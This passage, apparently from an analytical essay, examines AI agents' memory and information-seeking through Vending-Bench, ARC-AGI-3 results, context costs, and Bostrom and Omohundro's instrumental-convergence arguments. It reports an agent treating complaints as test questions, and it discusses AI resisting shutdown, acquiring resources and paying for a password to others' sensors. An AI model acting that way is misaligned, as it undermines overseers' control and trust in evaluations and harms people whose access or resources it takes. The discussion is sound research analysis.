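A model's weights are best suited to storing knowledge of the dynamics. Claude Fable 5.2 had apparently learned about Vending-Bench itself in training. According to 新智元, it recalled from the paper which hidden numbers determine each product's sales. It was right about the original version, but this didn't help it keep track of its stock. The agent suspected that supplier failures were traps and complaints were test questions. It also placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It finished twelfth,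 with $9,628. Andon Labs attributes only part of the low score to the agent's caution.

Knowledge of the state goes out of date much faster. In Sonnet's best run in 2025, the agent noted that it had 46 cans of Red Bull left and was selling six or seven a day. A week later, almost all of those cans would have been sold, and the figure of 46 would have been wrong by nearly that much. A note that also records the date and the rate of sale stays useful for longer, because the agent can use it to predict the remaining stock. After four days, the agent should expect 46 − 4 × 6.5 = 20 cans, give or take about five if customers come at random. This estimate is accurate enough to show that the agent should order soon, but not accurate enough to plan the last day's sales.

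Notes also can't help an agent remember anything if it never reads them. The Sonnet agents wrote a long summary of each day on the scratchpad but never retrieved any of these summaries. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may have helped anyway, as a form of reasoning. The human player kept shorter notes, mostly suppliers' addresses and account numbers.

### What a token of context costs

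Language models based on the transformer design process text in layers. In each layer, every token gets a *key*, which later tokens use to judge how relevant it is to them, and a *value*, which is the information they take from it. The computer stores these in a *key-value cache* so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for each new token. Each layer contains several attention mechanisms, or *heads*, that work in parallel. The cache needs this much memory per token:

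2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is for the key and the value. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. At 2 bytes per number, that gives

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token,

or about 33 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. The same text would take up roughly 400 kilobytes as a file on disk, since an English token averages about four characters. An agent can therefore keep a note at about one eighty-thousandth of the memory it would need in the cache, but the model can't use the note until it has read it back in.

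Newer models need much less. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released with open weights in January 2026, has 61 layers. In each layer, it compresses the keys and values for all its heads into a single list of 576 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the cache takes up

61 × 576 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token,

or about 7 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. If the model stored full keys and values for each of its 64 heads, it would need about 250 gigabytes. Llama uses a simpler method to save memory, in which 64 heads share 8 sets of keys and values.

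Another approach is to give only some layers access to the whole text. If 60 of Llama's 80 layers kept just the latest 4,096 tokens, the cache for 100,000 tokens would shrink from 33 gigabytes to 9. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, from 2026, use a related design in which three out of four layers keep a fixed-size summary. Developers can also store each number in one byte instead of two, which halves the cache. All these methods can lose detail.

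Compute grows with length as well, because attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. In a model of Llama's size, this takes about 2.6 million arithmetic operations per earlier token, while the rest of the network takes about 140 billion operations per new token whatever the length. Attention therefore adds 26 billion operations to each new token at 10,000 tokens of context and 262 billion at 100,000, which is more than the rest of the network uses. To read a whole text from the beginning, the model does this for every token, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the attention operations.

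DeepSeek-V3.2, from 2025, reduces this work with a small, fast scoring step that picks 2,048 earlier tokens. The main calculation ignores the rest. The model must still store the whole cache, because the scoring step may pick any part of it for a later token.

Trimming old messages also requires extra computation. The keys and values of later tokens depend on the tokens before them, so when a program removes the start of the history, the computer generally has to recalculate the cache for what remains. Many agent programs therefore wait until the window is nearly full and then replace a large block of history with a short summary, which engineers call *compaction*.

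The total cost of a run varies widely between models. Andon Labs calculates that one simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol earned 93% as much as Astra for about an eighth of the price. In AutoVend, GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and increased its assets by about 2.9 times as much.

### Using what is already in the context

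A fact can be in the context window and still have no effect on what the model does. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested this with the NoLiMa benchmark, in which the question and the relevant sentence share almost no words. For example, a long text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the opera house with Dresden. All 13 models accepted at least 128,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half their short-text scores. The score of GPT-4o, one of the better models, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

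Chroma, a company that sells a search database, reported a similar effect in July 2025. It asked 18 models questions about past conversations, first with the full record of about 113,000 tokens and then with only the 300 or so relevant tokens. The models did better with the short version. The result benefits Chroma commercially, but it agrees with NoLiMa's.

Models have improved since then. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test that involves finding the right one of eight very similar passages in a text of up to a million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the previous September, scored 18.5%. These are Anthropic's own measurements. Finding a passage is also easier than keeping a stock count, because a warehouse record may contain a hundred different figures for the same product, and the agent needs the latest one, adjusted for whatever it has sold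 since.

### Memory systems outside the model

Developers have built memory systems that extract facts from an agent's history, store them, and put only the relevant ones back into the context. In 2025 the company Mem0 tested its own system on conversations of about 26,000 tokens. The system answered 67% of questions correctly, compared with 73% for a model that read the whole conversation. But it was faster, giving 95% of its answers within 1.5 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for the model that read everything. The finding that the full text was more accurate is fairly credible, because Mem0 sells the memory system and had an interest in the opposite result. The comparison is only possible when the whole history fits into the context window, and the history of running a business for a year does not fit.

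These systems have the most trouble with facts that change. Yuanzhe Hu, Yu Wang and Julian McAuley (2025) gave memory agents long lists of facts in which later entries replaced earlier ones. When a question required the agent to combine several updated facts, every method they tested scored below 10%. A memory system that searches by similarity can return an old price because the old and new entries resemble each other. It needs a rule for deciding which entry is current, such as preferring the newest.

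The agents in AutoVend could write in a notebook that survived compaction, and they could query every stock figure. Even so, on day 163 an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash asked to send four units of a product to each of four sites when the warehouse had only three left. After the requests failed, it sent the three units to one site. On day 168 it made the same four impossible requests and fixed them the same way.

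## Finding out the rules of an unknown game: ARC-AGI-3

The agents in Vending-Bench already had a fair idea of how shops work, and most of their mistakes were about the current state of the business. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, is a set of 135 small video games in which the player sees the current screen but has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, released it in March 2026 to measure how efficiently AI systems learn something unfamiliar.

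### What the player sees

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Each game allows some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces the games, which contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as green for "go". A language model receives the grid as text. ARC Prize tells it which actions are available, that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

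Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. Nothing on the screen moves until the player acts, so its knowledge stays current however long it thinks. The games are also deterministic, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes, so the player can answer with one key press a question that would take the tiger agent several noisy reports.

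Finding out what a key does is often easier than working out how to use it to win. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 played a game called cd82. By its sixth action, the model had seen that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint. It never worked out that it had to copy a pattern in the corner of the screen by turning the container the right way and then dipping it, and it scored zero.

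### What an action costs

Only actions count toward the score, so a model can reason for as long as it likes before each one. For each level the agent completes,

level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²,

with a cap for agents that use fewer actions than the human baseline. The baseline comes from about ten members of the public who tried each game without instructions. ARC Prize ranks those who completed the level and takes a player near the middle, such as the third of five.

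Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the human baseline for the first three levels is 10, 20 and 30 actions, and an agent takes 20, 25 and 60, then gets stuck on the fourth. Its level scores are 0.25, 0.64 and 0.25, and its score for the game is

(1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15.2%.

If it had matched the baseline on all three levels, it would still have scored only 6/15, or 40%.

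Pressing a key just to see what it does counts as an action, so exploring lowers the agent's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that nobody tells the models how ARC Prize will score them. They have to decide how much to explore without knowing how much an observation will lower their score, whereas the tiger agent knew that each report would subtract a point.

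ARC Prize often says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two testers completed each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which only 145, or 42%, succeeded. All ten testers completed one of the games, but only 2 of 14 completed another. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. A forum commenter, momom2, complained that the foundation had chosen its measures to guarantee high human scores. The complaint is fair about the 100% figure, which combines the successes of many people. But the first AI scores were tiny even compared with the average tester's estimated 48%.

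### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

A model plays through a *harness*, a program that sends it each screen and controls how much of the earlier play it can still see. ARC Prize's Standard harness is nearly the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness uses the context management that the model's developer built.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness and reasoning effort |
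|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard, maximum |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard, high |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard, maximum |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter, high |
| December 4 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider Adapter |

The first five scores are for the same 55 unpublished games. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was only time to test that model at high effort, so it might have done better at maximum effort. The December score comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results.

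The early scores are not quite comparable with the later ones because ARC Prize changed its instructions when it tested Claude Opus 4.8, inviting models to carry notes forward from one action to the next. ARC Prize explained in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* that it didn't retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. But Opus 4.8 scored only 1.5% with the new instructions, so they can't account for most of the rise since then.

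Astra made up a shorthand for its notes in each game and used it to record where objects were, which cell controlled what, and the next few steps of its plan. In a separate test, where it could also run code, it built an explicit world model of a maze game with guards from its own observations. It wrote programs to find routes and predict the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against the screen.

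With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. But its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed. The score counts only actions, so a model can improve it by replacing observations with computation.

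### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

In July, OpenAI described the Standard harness as discarding the model's private reasoning after every action. The model can still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. When the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the model can look back over at most about 42 screens. For Astra, the Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and summarizes old history instead of dropping it.

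ARC Prize ran Astra on both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures come from different rows of the results table. At high reasoning effort, changing the harness raised Astra's score from 54.8% to 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. The article also corrects a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. TNW's own coverage had repeated the comparison.

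The table suggests that on the Standard harness Astra often worked out a rule and then lost it. That loss may also explain why low reasoning effort did worse than none. The harness keeps a model's replies but not its private reasoning, and a model that can't reason in private may put more of its thinking into its replies. This is only a guess, but comparing the notes from the two runs could test it.

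OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the public games, keeping the model's private reasoning and summarizing old history raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of memory, because each changed two things at once and nobody published scores for either change alone. OpenAI also trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so without it they may do worse than a model that had learned to rely on written notes. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it can't check what Astra remembered.

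Some harnesses also supply advice about the game. In a variant of one public game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Such advice is a less likely explanation for Astra's gain, since the adapter uses general features and Astra did well on nearly all the games.

The harness also affects comparisons between companies. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features that Claude's interface already had. If so, part of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in July may have come from the interface.

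### Three ways to explore

The simplest way to explore is to act at random. On the first level of the public game ls20, random play wins once in 355 attempts. The designers generally aimed for levels that random play would win no more than once in 10,000 attempts, so a random player would use far too many actions to score well. In a trial round in the summer of 2025, Tufa Labs' winning program learned to predict which actions would change the screen and tried those first. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It wasted fewer actions than random play would, but it still relied mostly on luck to find a winning sequence.

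An agent can also seek *novelty* by preferring states it has rarely visited, or seek *expected information gain* by preferring actions whose results should change its model the most. Suppose one button either always opens a door or never does, and the agent considers both equally likely. Pressing it once yields one bit of information. Another button makes a panel of lights flash at random. Once the agent knows this, it learns nothing more about how the game works by pressing the button again. But an agent that seeks novelty may keep pressing it, because every pattern of lights looks new. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

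An agent can also value information gain as well as reward. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* simulates such an agent, which repeatedly chooses between a small certain reward and a larger one with an unknown probability. When that probability was 50%, the agent tried the uncertain option for about ten rounds and then preferred the certain one, but at 75% it kept choosing the uncertain option. It explored less as it became more confident, without a separate rule for when to stop.

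No exploration method is best everywhere. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, compared several in a grid world with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava, running each agent five times for 10,000 steps. The agent that sought information gain discovered the most, but it often slid off the ice into the lava and died. Learning the odds of slipping takes many visits. If the true chance is 50%, an estimate based on 100 tries is still typically off by about 5 percentage points. An agent that sought *empowerment*, meaning control over what happens next, stayed where it started and never died. An agent that added the two motives together explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death.

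Mantiuk and colleagues found a smaller advantage for the combination when the agent also had to learn its own description of the world from images. There is less reason to be cautious in ARC-AGI-3, where a mistake only uses up actions and nothing happens at random.

### Too little information, or too much

ARC Prize examined 160 replays of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which both scored below 0.5%, and found that they failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a theory too early. In one game, it completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push shapes into place, but it kept its theory and never recovered. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to act on it. In a game about mirrored movement, it noticed the mirroring, then considered Tetris, Frogger and Pong. AI tools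 did much of the analysis, and a person checked it. The examples don't show how common each failure was.

Other studies have found errors in both directions. Thomas Schmied and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a choice among options with unknown average rewards. The models tended to settle on the best option they had found, leaving up to 55% of the options untried. Alejandro Cuadron and colleagues (2025) studied 4,018 attempts by AI agents to fix software. Agents that reasoned at length instead of running code and looking at the result solved fewer problems. Choosing the attempts with less of this behavior improved performance by almost 30% and reduced computing costs by 43%.

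Cheng Qian and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem, with models calling tools such as web search for things they already knew. After training to recognize what they knew, the models used tools 24% less and performed over 37% better. Unneeded search results can distract a language model from the problem, even though free information can't make the expected result worse for an ideal agent.

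All three studies used models much older than Astra, so their numbers are weak evidence of how often current agents make these errors. But their results make it unlikely that one instruction, such as "gather more information", would suit every task.

### Being able to explore and being inclined to

An agent may gather too little information because it doesn't know how to find more, or because it knows how but doesn't do it. Schmied and colleagues distinguished these cases by telling a model to use a standard rule that gives a bonus to rarely tried options. The model worked through the rule correctly 87% of the time. When it did, it still chose the option with the best results so far 58% of the time, and the correct option under the rule only 21%. Rewarding the models for good choices during training made them explore more.

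Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang (2025) tested ability more directly by giving models problems with one missing fact and asking them to choose the question that would supply it. Leading models at the time chose the right question for only 40 to 50% of the logic and planning problems. Since the task required them to choose a question, reluctance to ask can't explain the result.

ARC-AGI-3 also mainly tests ability, because a player told to win can hardly do so without exploring. Astra's scores are good evidence that it can learn the rules of a small deterministic game from few observations. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would check a storeroom before reordering, or investigate its surroundings when no task required it. To measure inclination, researchers could give an agent a game it already knows how to win, tell it the penalty for each action, and count how many actions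 it uses to find out more.

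## Why many goals make information worth seeking: Bostrom's argument

Even an agent that is good at exploring needs a reason to explore. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nearly all sufficiently intelligent agents would share certain reasons for action, whatever their goals. Their arguments mostly concern survival and resources. Bostrom discusses information in only one sentence and some qualifications, so the argument for seeking it needs some reconstruction.

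### From resources to information

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI systems that can rewrite their own programs would have four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. None of these is a drive for information, although he expected the drive for efficiency to govern which memories a system keeps. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, added that goal-seeking systems would try to model their own operation and improve themselves. He called these tendencies drives because they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

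He explained the reasoning in a talk in November 2007, using the example of a machine whose only goal is to win games of chess. It can't win games while it is off, so it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, even though nobody had built in a wish to survive. It would also want more resources, because resources help with almost any goal.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized this into the thesis that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue convergent instrumental goals, because these help with so many final goals. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He discusses information under cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning leads to better decisions, he argues, and for similar reasons agents will "tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information".

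Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. An AI system might therefore be very intelligent and have no curiosity. Such a system would seek information only because it could use the information for something else.

Bostrom qualified the claim heavily. Some knowledge is useless. For example, an agent with inconsistent beliefs could lose money to a clever bookmaker, but it has little reason to find and fix the inconsistencies if it never bets. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Acquiring knowledge takes time and effort, and keeping it takes storage and processing. An agent may also do better to remain ignorant if others can see what it knows, or if ignorance is part of its goal.

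One of Bostrom's examples is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

### The argument in three premises

An agent has a reason to seek a piece of information if three things are true:

1. How well its actions serve its goal depends on something it is uncertain about.
2. Learning about that thing could change which action is best.
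3. The expected gain is greater than the cost of learning.

Bostrom's qualifications cover cases where one of these fails. The settled sea squirt has few actions left, so hardly anything it could learn would change what it does. An agent with a good adviser gains little from studying the subject for itself. Good's theorem, within its limits, guarantees only that free information doesn't lower an agent's expected result, not that the information is worth the resources needed to get it.

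A small calculation shows how many goals might satisfy all three premises. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, and a fact it doesn't know has two equally likely values. Its goal gives each of the four combinations a value between 0 and 1, which we pick at random. If the agent learns the fact before choosing, it can take the better action in each case and averages 2/3. Otherwise it averages 37/60, or about 0.617, so the average gain from learning the fact is 0.05.

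For half of these random goals, learning the fact doesn't help, because the same action is better whichever value the fact has. With ten actions instead of two, this is true of only one goal in ten. So if information is free, agents with many options will usually have some use for it, even if their goals are very different.

The result changes quickly once learning has a cost c. With two actions, the share of goals for which the fact is worth learning is

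½ × (1 − 2c)⁴.

The fact is worth learning for 50% of goals when it is free, about 20% when it costs 0.1, and 3% when it costs 0.25. The calculation also overstates these shares by assuming that the fact affects every goal, when most facts have nothing to do with most goals.

### Facts about ends and facts about means

Imagine that one agent collects stamps, another maps caves and a third looks for new medicines. Only the collector has a use for a stamp catalog. But all three can use information about how much money, electricity and time they have, which of their tools work, and who might help or interfere with them. These facts are about the means all three use to pursue their goals, so they are the best candidates for information that nearly any agent would want.

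An agent may face unusual questions about its own situation. For example, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent agent might think it fairly likely that it is living in a computer simulation. Its reasons for acting would then depend on what kind of simulation it thinks it is in.

Even these facts aren't useful to every agent. An agent whose electricity supply is guaranteed doesn't need to monitor it. Agents that need the same kind of fact may also need different amounts of detail. For example, an agent planning a year's work may need to know more about its power supply than one that only has to know the power will last an hour.

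Agents that want different facts can still want the same means of finding them. The stamp collector and the medicine researcher, for example, would both want a library card. The argument therefore supports the prediction that agents with different goals will want search engines, cameras and data access more strongly than it supports any prediction about what they will look up.

### A test for when an observation can help

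Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give an exact test for part of this argument. They draw a decision as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Their example is a computer program that predicts the university grades of applicants. The main chain is

race → high school → quality of education → grade → accuracy of the prediction.

A separate arrow runs from the predicted grade to accuracy, because accuracy depends on both the prediction and the real grade. The program takes each applicant's high school and gender as inputs, so arrows also run from both to the predicted grade. In this imaginary university, gender has no effect on grades.

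The test for whether a variable could be worth observing starts by adding an arrow from it to the decision, as though the agent could see it. The decision and everything else the agent sees are then treated as known. The variable could be worth observing if an open route connects it to an outcome that the decision affects. A known variable blocks a route when it is a link in a chain of causes or a common cause of the variables on either side of it. Where two arrows on a route meet at the same variable, the route is blocked unless the agent knows that variable or something it affects.

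Gender fails the test because its only arrow leads to the prediction. High school passes because it is connected to accuracy through education and grades. Race fails if the program has access to the high school, because race then adds no information about the grade, but it passes if the university withholds the high school.

Observing a variable that fails the test never helps, whatever the probabilities and values are, while observing one that passes helps for at least one set of probabilities and values. Everitt and colleagues proved that no test based on the arrows alone could rule out more variables. The test applies to a single decision and to variables that the decision doesn't influence, and using it requires already knowing what causes what.

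The same method can check whether information is useful for many goals. Suppose a robot might have to deliver parcels, clean rooms or guard a building. Its battery level affects success at all three tasks, so knowing it is useful for each one unless the robot already has that information from another source. Knowing which room is dirty is useful only for cleaning.

But the test doesn't measure how much an observation is worth, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, and it leaves out what an agent gives up to make it. So the test can show that many agents could use a piece of information, but not that any of them should seek it.

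### From information to sensors and computers

An agent that values information can also value control over its sources. Everitt and colleagues' *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) shows that controlling a variable can be worthwhile because it improves what the agent observes, even if the variable has no other effect on success. In the paper's example of a step count, an agent can benefit from choosing how the count depends on other things, for instance by making it track more closely how far someone has walked. Fixing the count at a particular number would be worthless, because it would then contain no information.

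Economists call demand for something *derived* when people want it only for what it helps to produce, as bakers want ovens to make bread. An agent's demand for sensors, computers and memory can likewise be derived from its demand for information. It should add each of these until the gain from one more unit no longer exceeds the cost.

Suppose an agent averages the readings of n sensors with independent errors. Its remaining error makes it lose 100/n, and each sensor costs 1. The total loss is

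100/n + n,

which is lowest at ten sensors, where it is 20. The tenth sensor reduces the error loss by 1.11, which is more than it costs. An eleventh would reduce it by only 0.91.

The agent's other resources affect how many sensors it should have. If computing adds 3 to the cost of using each sensor, the agent should have only five. Cheaper computers therefore increase its demand for sensors. Access to other people's data can also increase this demand. If a password let the agent use someone else's sensors for 0.25 each, it should use twenty, and its total loss would fall from 20 to 10, so it should be willing to pay up to 10 for the password.

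Memory saves the agent from making the same observation twice. If taking a reading uses 1 unit of resources and there is a 10% chance that the agent will need it again while it is still accurate, keeping it saves 0.1 units on average. The agent should store the reading if storage uses less than that.

The agent also wants more information when more is at stake. If errors mattered 100 times as much in the first example, the agent should have 100 sensors instead of ten. The number it should have is still limited as long as each sensor costs something.

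Bostrom expects that limit to be very high for an agent with advanced technology. Even if the agent cared only about its home planet, it could use resources from elsewhere to build computers that calculate better ways to use the resources at home. It might collect the distant resources with spacecraft that copy themselves, so it would have to build and launch only one. Each extra computer might help very little, but adding it would also take the agent very little effort. This argument depends on technology that doesn't exist, and on the agent having no strong rivals.

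### What the formal models leave out

Two well-known mathematical models support parts of Bostrom's thesis, but neither is about information. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the universe as a set of separate regions, and an agent can use up or produce resources in each. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, but could use that region's resources to do better elsewhere than it could without them. If taking the resources uses up nothing the agent needs for that better plan, every optimal strategy includes taking resources from the region.

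In the simplest example, each region is a row of ones and zeros. The agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a digit anywhere to get a unit of energy, then use that energy to change a zero to a one. As long as the regions it cares about have enough zeros to change, it burns nearly every digit in the region it doesn't care about.

This agent always finds the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that this practically assumes the agent is omniscient, which would leave it nothing to learn. They suggest that a model of limited agents might reveal further convergent goals, such as acquiring computing power or working out difficult logical truths.

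*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In its main example, an agent can go left or right, and going right gives it every option that going left does and one more. Whenever a set of rewards makes left better, swapping the two sides' rewards makes right better. Going right is therefore optimal for more goals than going left. By similar reasoning, most goals in the video game Pac-Man make it better to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

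Their agent also sees the whole state and acts optimally, so it has no use for an observation. Turner and colleagues leave agents that see only part of the state to future work. Their reasoning does not extend directly to information, even though an agent that looks first has more plans available. With two actions and two possible observations, it has four plans instead of two. For half of the random goals in the earlier calculation, the agent still gained nothing from the extra plans, and for the other half it gained only if it gave up little enough to look.

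### The agent that keeps checking its paperclips

Bostrom gives an example of how a small goal could lead an agent to seek information endlessly. The agent has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification, and to fix any mistakes. Then it can check again. Each check helps less than the one before, but the agent will continue as long as it has nothing better to do.

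Suppose success is worth 1, and the chance that something is wrong starts at 1%. Each check, including any repair, halves that chance. The kth check is then worth

0.01 / 2ᵏ.

An agent that loses one millionth on each check stops after 13, because the thirteenth gains it about 1.2 millionths and the fourteenth would gain it only 0.6 millionths.

| Cost of each check | Checks before the agent stops | Remaining chance of failure |
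|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 1 in 800 |
| 0.0001 | 6 | 1 in 6,400 |
| 0.000001 | 13 | 1 in 819,200 |
| 0.000000000001 | 33 | 1 in 859 billion |
| Nothing | Never stops | Approaches zero |

The agent stops checking fairly soon even if each check uses very few resources. Reducing the resources used per check by a factor of a million adds only 20 checks. The agent would keep checking forever only if checks used no resources, which seems impossible because every check takes time and energy.

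However, a check is free in the relevant sense if it uses up nothing that matters to the agent's own goal. If the agent cares only about the paperclips and has no other use for its electricity, it loses nothing by using the electricity for checks, even if people nearby need it.

The halving is also optimistic, because some errors repeat, like the tiger agent's echo. If two tangled paperclips always look like one through the agent's camera, the agent has a reason to get a different camera or ask someone else to count. An agent with a strong enough reason to keep checking may therefore seek new sources instead of repeating its observations.

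The result also depends on how the agent's designers state the goal. If the agent only has to be 99.9% sure of success, it can stop after four checks. If the paperclips count only if they are ready by five o'clock, checking them at six is pointless because any repair would come too late.

### Objections to convergence

In a 2024 paper, *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He found that such an agent is somewhat more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, options that preserve its present desires, and options that give it more choices later. He didn't find a similar tendency toward the other means on Bostrom's list. He concluded that these tendencies give at best weak support to Bostrom's fears about superintelligence.

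A simple example shows why leaving less to chance can have an advantage. One option leads to a definite outcome, while two others each lead to one of two outcomes on the toss of a coin. If the agent's values for all the outcomes are random, the value of each gamble is an average, so it is less likely to be extreme. With values from a bell curve, the definite option is the best of the three about 37% of the time, compared with the 33% we would expect if all three were alike. (It is also the worst 37% of the time.)

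Gathering information before acting often leaves less to chance and keeps choices open. Gallow's results may therefore support Bostrom's sentence about information more than his claims about resources. But a 37% chance is only slightly more than a third, and even a modest amount of time or effort spent gathering information could cancel that small advantage.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a different objection to the argument about resources. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if it promotes one of the agent's goals, and Sharadin asks what "promotes" means. The obvious answer is that the action makes success more likely, which requires a baseline for comparison.

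Sharadin's example is Artie, who wants a job. He will get it if he writes to the department head or the dean, but not if he writes to the president. If he doesn't write to the head, he will write to the dean. Writing to the head therefore guarantees him the job but doesn't make it more likely, because he would otherwise write to the dean and get it anyway. Sharadin's solution is to always name the alternative an action is compared with. Writing to the head promotes Artie's goal compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the dean.

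The argument looks weaker when we do the same for resources. Acquiring an extreme amount rather than nothing would promote almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if an agent has to choose between the two, and Sharadin notes that even a basic income would prevent that. An agent with a reason to acquire an extreme amount rather than a moderate one would be more worrying, but many goals don't provide that reason. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin argues that the main rival account, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it better, doesn't support Bostrom's argument either.

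Sharadin doesn't apply this to information, but it's easy to do so. It helps someone buying gum to know whether the shop is open, but not to know the shop's accounts as well.

The paperclip example suggests one reply. A million dollars might persuade the owner of a closed shop to open it, so the chance of success is slightly lower with only one dollar. Likewise, a little more information could nearly always prevent some unlikely failure. But Sharadin expects such reasons to be extremely weak, and the table of checks supports that as long as gathering information takes resources. The reply works best for agents that ignore the burdens they impose on others.

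Another reply is that agents won't have random goals. Developers choose tasks that people want done, and many of these, such as running a shop, forecasting the weather or doing research, take a long time and depend on uncertain facts. Sharadin considers a similar reply about resources, but objects that it gives up Bostrom's aim of predicting what agents will do without knowing their goals. That is right, but someone who wants to know about the AI systems that companies build doesn't need such a general prediction. The case for information is also easier to make than the case for resources, because it doesn't depend on agents wanting extreme amounts.

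Short-term goals remain an exception. Suppose an agent loses 10 units of reward by learning something, then gains 1 unit at every step, starting now. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the total gain is 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. Learning is therefore worthwhile only when γ is above 0.9. Turner and colleagues' result also doesn't hold for an agent that cares only about the next step, since left and right are then equally likely to be better. Agents with one-step goals don't need a world model anyway.

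An agent can have a distant goal and still not need to keep learning. A fish that releases thousands of eggs into the sea will have descendants if a few survive, and it doesn't need to know which ones.

### Designs that weaken the motive

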